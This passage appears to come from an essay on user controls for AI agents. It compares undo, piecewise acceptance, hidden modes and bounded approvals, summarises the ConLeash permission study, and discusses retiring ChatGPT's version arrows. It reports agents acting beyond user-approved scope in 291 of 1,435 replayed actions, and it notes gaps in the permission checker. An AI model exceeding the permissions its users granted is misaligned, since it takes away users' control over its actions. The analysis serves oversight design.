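A company that finds full control too complicated or too slow can still give users more options than accepting or aborting. Each of the designs below solves a different problem.

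| Design | What it solves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and checkpoints (saved states to return to) | The user notices a mistake after the agent has acted | Storage, and good work done since the checkpoint; no help with sent emails or leaked passwords |
| Accepting changes piece by piece | One bad change spoils an otherwise good result | Reading time, and combinations that don't work together |
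| Advanced modes, hidden by default | Most users don't want the extra controls on screen | Upkeep for a small group, and some people who need the mode never find it |
| Approvals limited to stated bounds | "Always allow" permits far more than the user meant | More complicated prompts, and errors in working out what each action does |

Undo takes the least effort from users because they don't have to predict anything. They can let the agent work, look at the result and go back if they dislike it. But restoring a checkpoint reverses everything the agent has done since, including the parts it got right.

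Accepting changes one at a time avoids this, but the changes may depend on each other. A user can accept or reject ten separate changes in 1,024 combinations, and the agent has designed only the one in which the user accepts them all. In code, a user might accept a function's new name but reject the edits that make the rest of the program use it. The interface can reduce the problem by grouping changes that belong together, so that the user accepts or rejects the hotel and its matching airport transfer together.

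Moving the arrows to an advanced mode might have been the easiest compromise. But hardly anyone may find a hidden control, and the company may then treat low usage as proof that nobody wanted it. Hiding also suits some controls much better than others. A novelist who compares drafts every day will learn where the setting is, but someone whose agent is deleting email won't have time to search for stop or undo, so those controls belong on the main screen.

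### Approvals with bounds

Bounded approvals are the most thoroughly tested of these designs. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tests them through ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, such as email or a file system. If a user clicks "Always Allow" on an ordinary prompt for a file-search tool, the agent can search every folder the tool can reach. ConLeash instead offers approvals of different breadth, such as "this file only" or "anything in the sales folder."

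To decide whether to ask again, ConLeash has a language model reduce each action to four properties: where the action reads from, where it sends data, how sensitive the data is and what effects it has. Call this description φ. The action goes ahead without a prompt if

φ ⊑ φ′

for some φ′ that the user has already approved. The symbol means that φ is no broader than φ′ on any of the four properties. After the user has approved reading in the sales folder, another search there passes. A search of the whole home directory fails on the first property, and deleting a sales file fails on the last, so both bring up a new prompt. Users can also write absolute rules in plain language, such as never sending files outside the project to outsiders, and these override any approval.

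In the user study, 16 people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and every lasting permission under ConLeash had a limit. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions because they fell within earlier approvals. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. In three further tasks, each participant wrote a rule for a live agent, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 rules. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to enforce.

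These results show that people will accept limits when a prompt offers them. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the study counted the permissions people granted, not the harmful actions they refused. When an agent crosses a boundary, ConLeash protects the user by showing another prompt, and only three of the 16 participants had reported reading prompts carefully. The short tasks may also have made the ordinary prompts look better or worse than they are in daily use. Thirteen participants said they normally click "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, yet in the study they rarely did so with the ordinary version.

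Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. By their count, the agents went beyond what the user had approved in 291 of 1,435 actions, and ConLeash flagged 278 of these. Claude Code's automatic check caught six, but that check looks for dangerous actions, and working in a second folder is often harmless. ConLeash's 278 flags would burden users with an average of five to six prompts a session, not counting false alarms.

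ConLeash is also slower than its advertised overhead of 8.2 milliseconds per action, which covers only checking the rules. The language model first takes 4.69 seconds to describe each action, which adds more than two minutes to a session of about 29 actions. Storing earlier descriptions could remove most of this delay. Mistakes in the descriptions are harder to fix, and the program has no terms for some rules. On a set of scripted sessions, it missed 15 of 356 steps that broke a user's rule, partly because it couldn't, for example, identify which calendar guests were outsiders.

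Users set these boundaries while looking at a real request, which may be easier than writing standing rules before the agent has done anything. But ConLeash can't yet express time-based limits, such as a permission that lasts only for today.

### When a control has to go

A company that has good reason to remove a control can still make the removal less costly for the people who relied on it.

Advance notice is the easiest measure. OpenAI gives 90 days' warning before it retires a model, and the same warning for the version arrows would have let writers finish a project or save the versions they needed. It would also have spared users from clearing caches and switching browsers to fix a problem that wasn't on their side. The notice should go next to the control, where the people who use it will see it.

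An export should preserve what the control gave access to, in a form that people can read. For ChatGPT's hidden versions, a page for each chat showing its versions side by side would have served users better than the raw data file. Even a good export saves only the content, so a writer can copy an old opening from it but can't continue the conversation from that point.

Some users need an opt-out. If a setting let users keep the arrows, perhaps only those who chose it would have to wait for the whole conversation to load. The company would then have to maintain two designs, so it could reasonably set an end date for the old one or drop it once few people use it. An opt-out makes no sense when the control itself is the hazard, such as a privacy setting that doesn't protect anything.

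Before deciding any of this, the company should find out what people do with the control. A count of clicks is a poor guide, because someone may use undo once a year to rescue a month's work. For the arrows, a better measure would be how often people went back to an earlier version and continued from it. The company could then remove the control for a random half of the people who had used it and compare the two halves on how many corrections they type, how many tasks they abandon and how many of them leave.

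Restricting the test to people who use the control makes harm much easier to detect. If only 2% of users do, the average effect across everyone is 50 times smaller than the effect on them. The required sample grows with the square of that ratio, so a test on all users would need about 2,500 times as many people, assuming that behaviour varies equally in both groups. An ordinary product test could easily miss the harm from removing a control that some users depended on every day.
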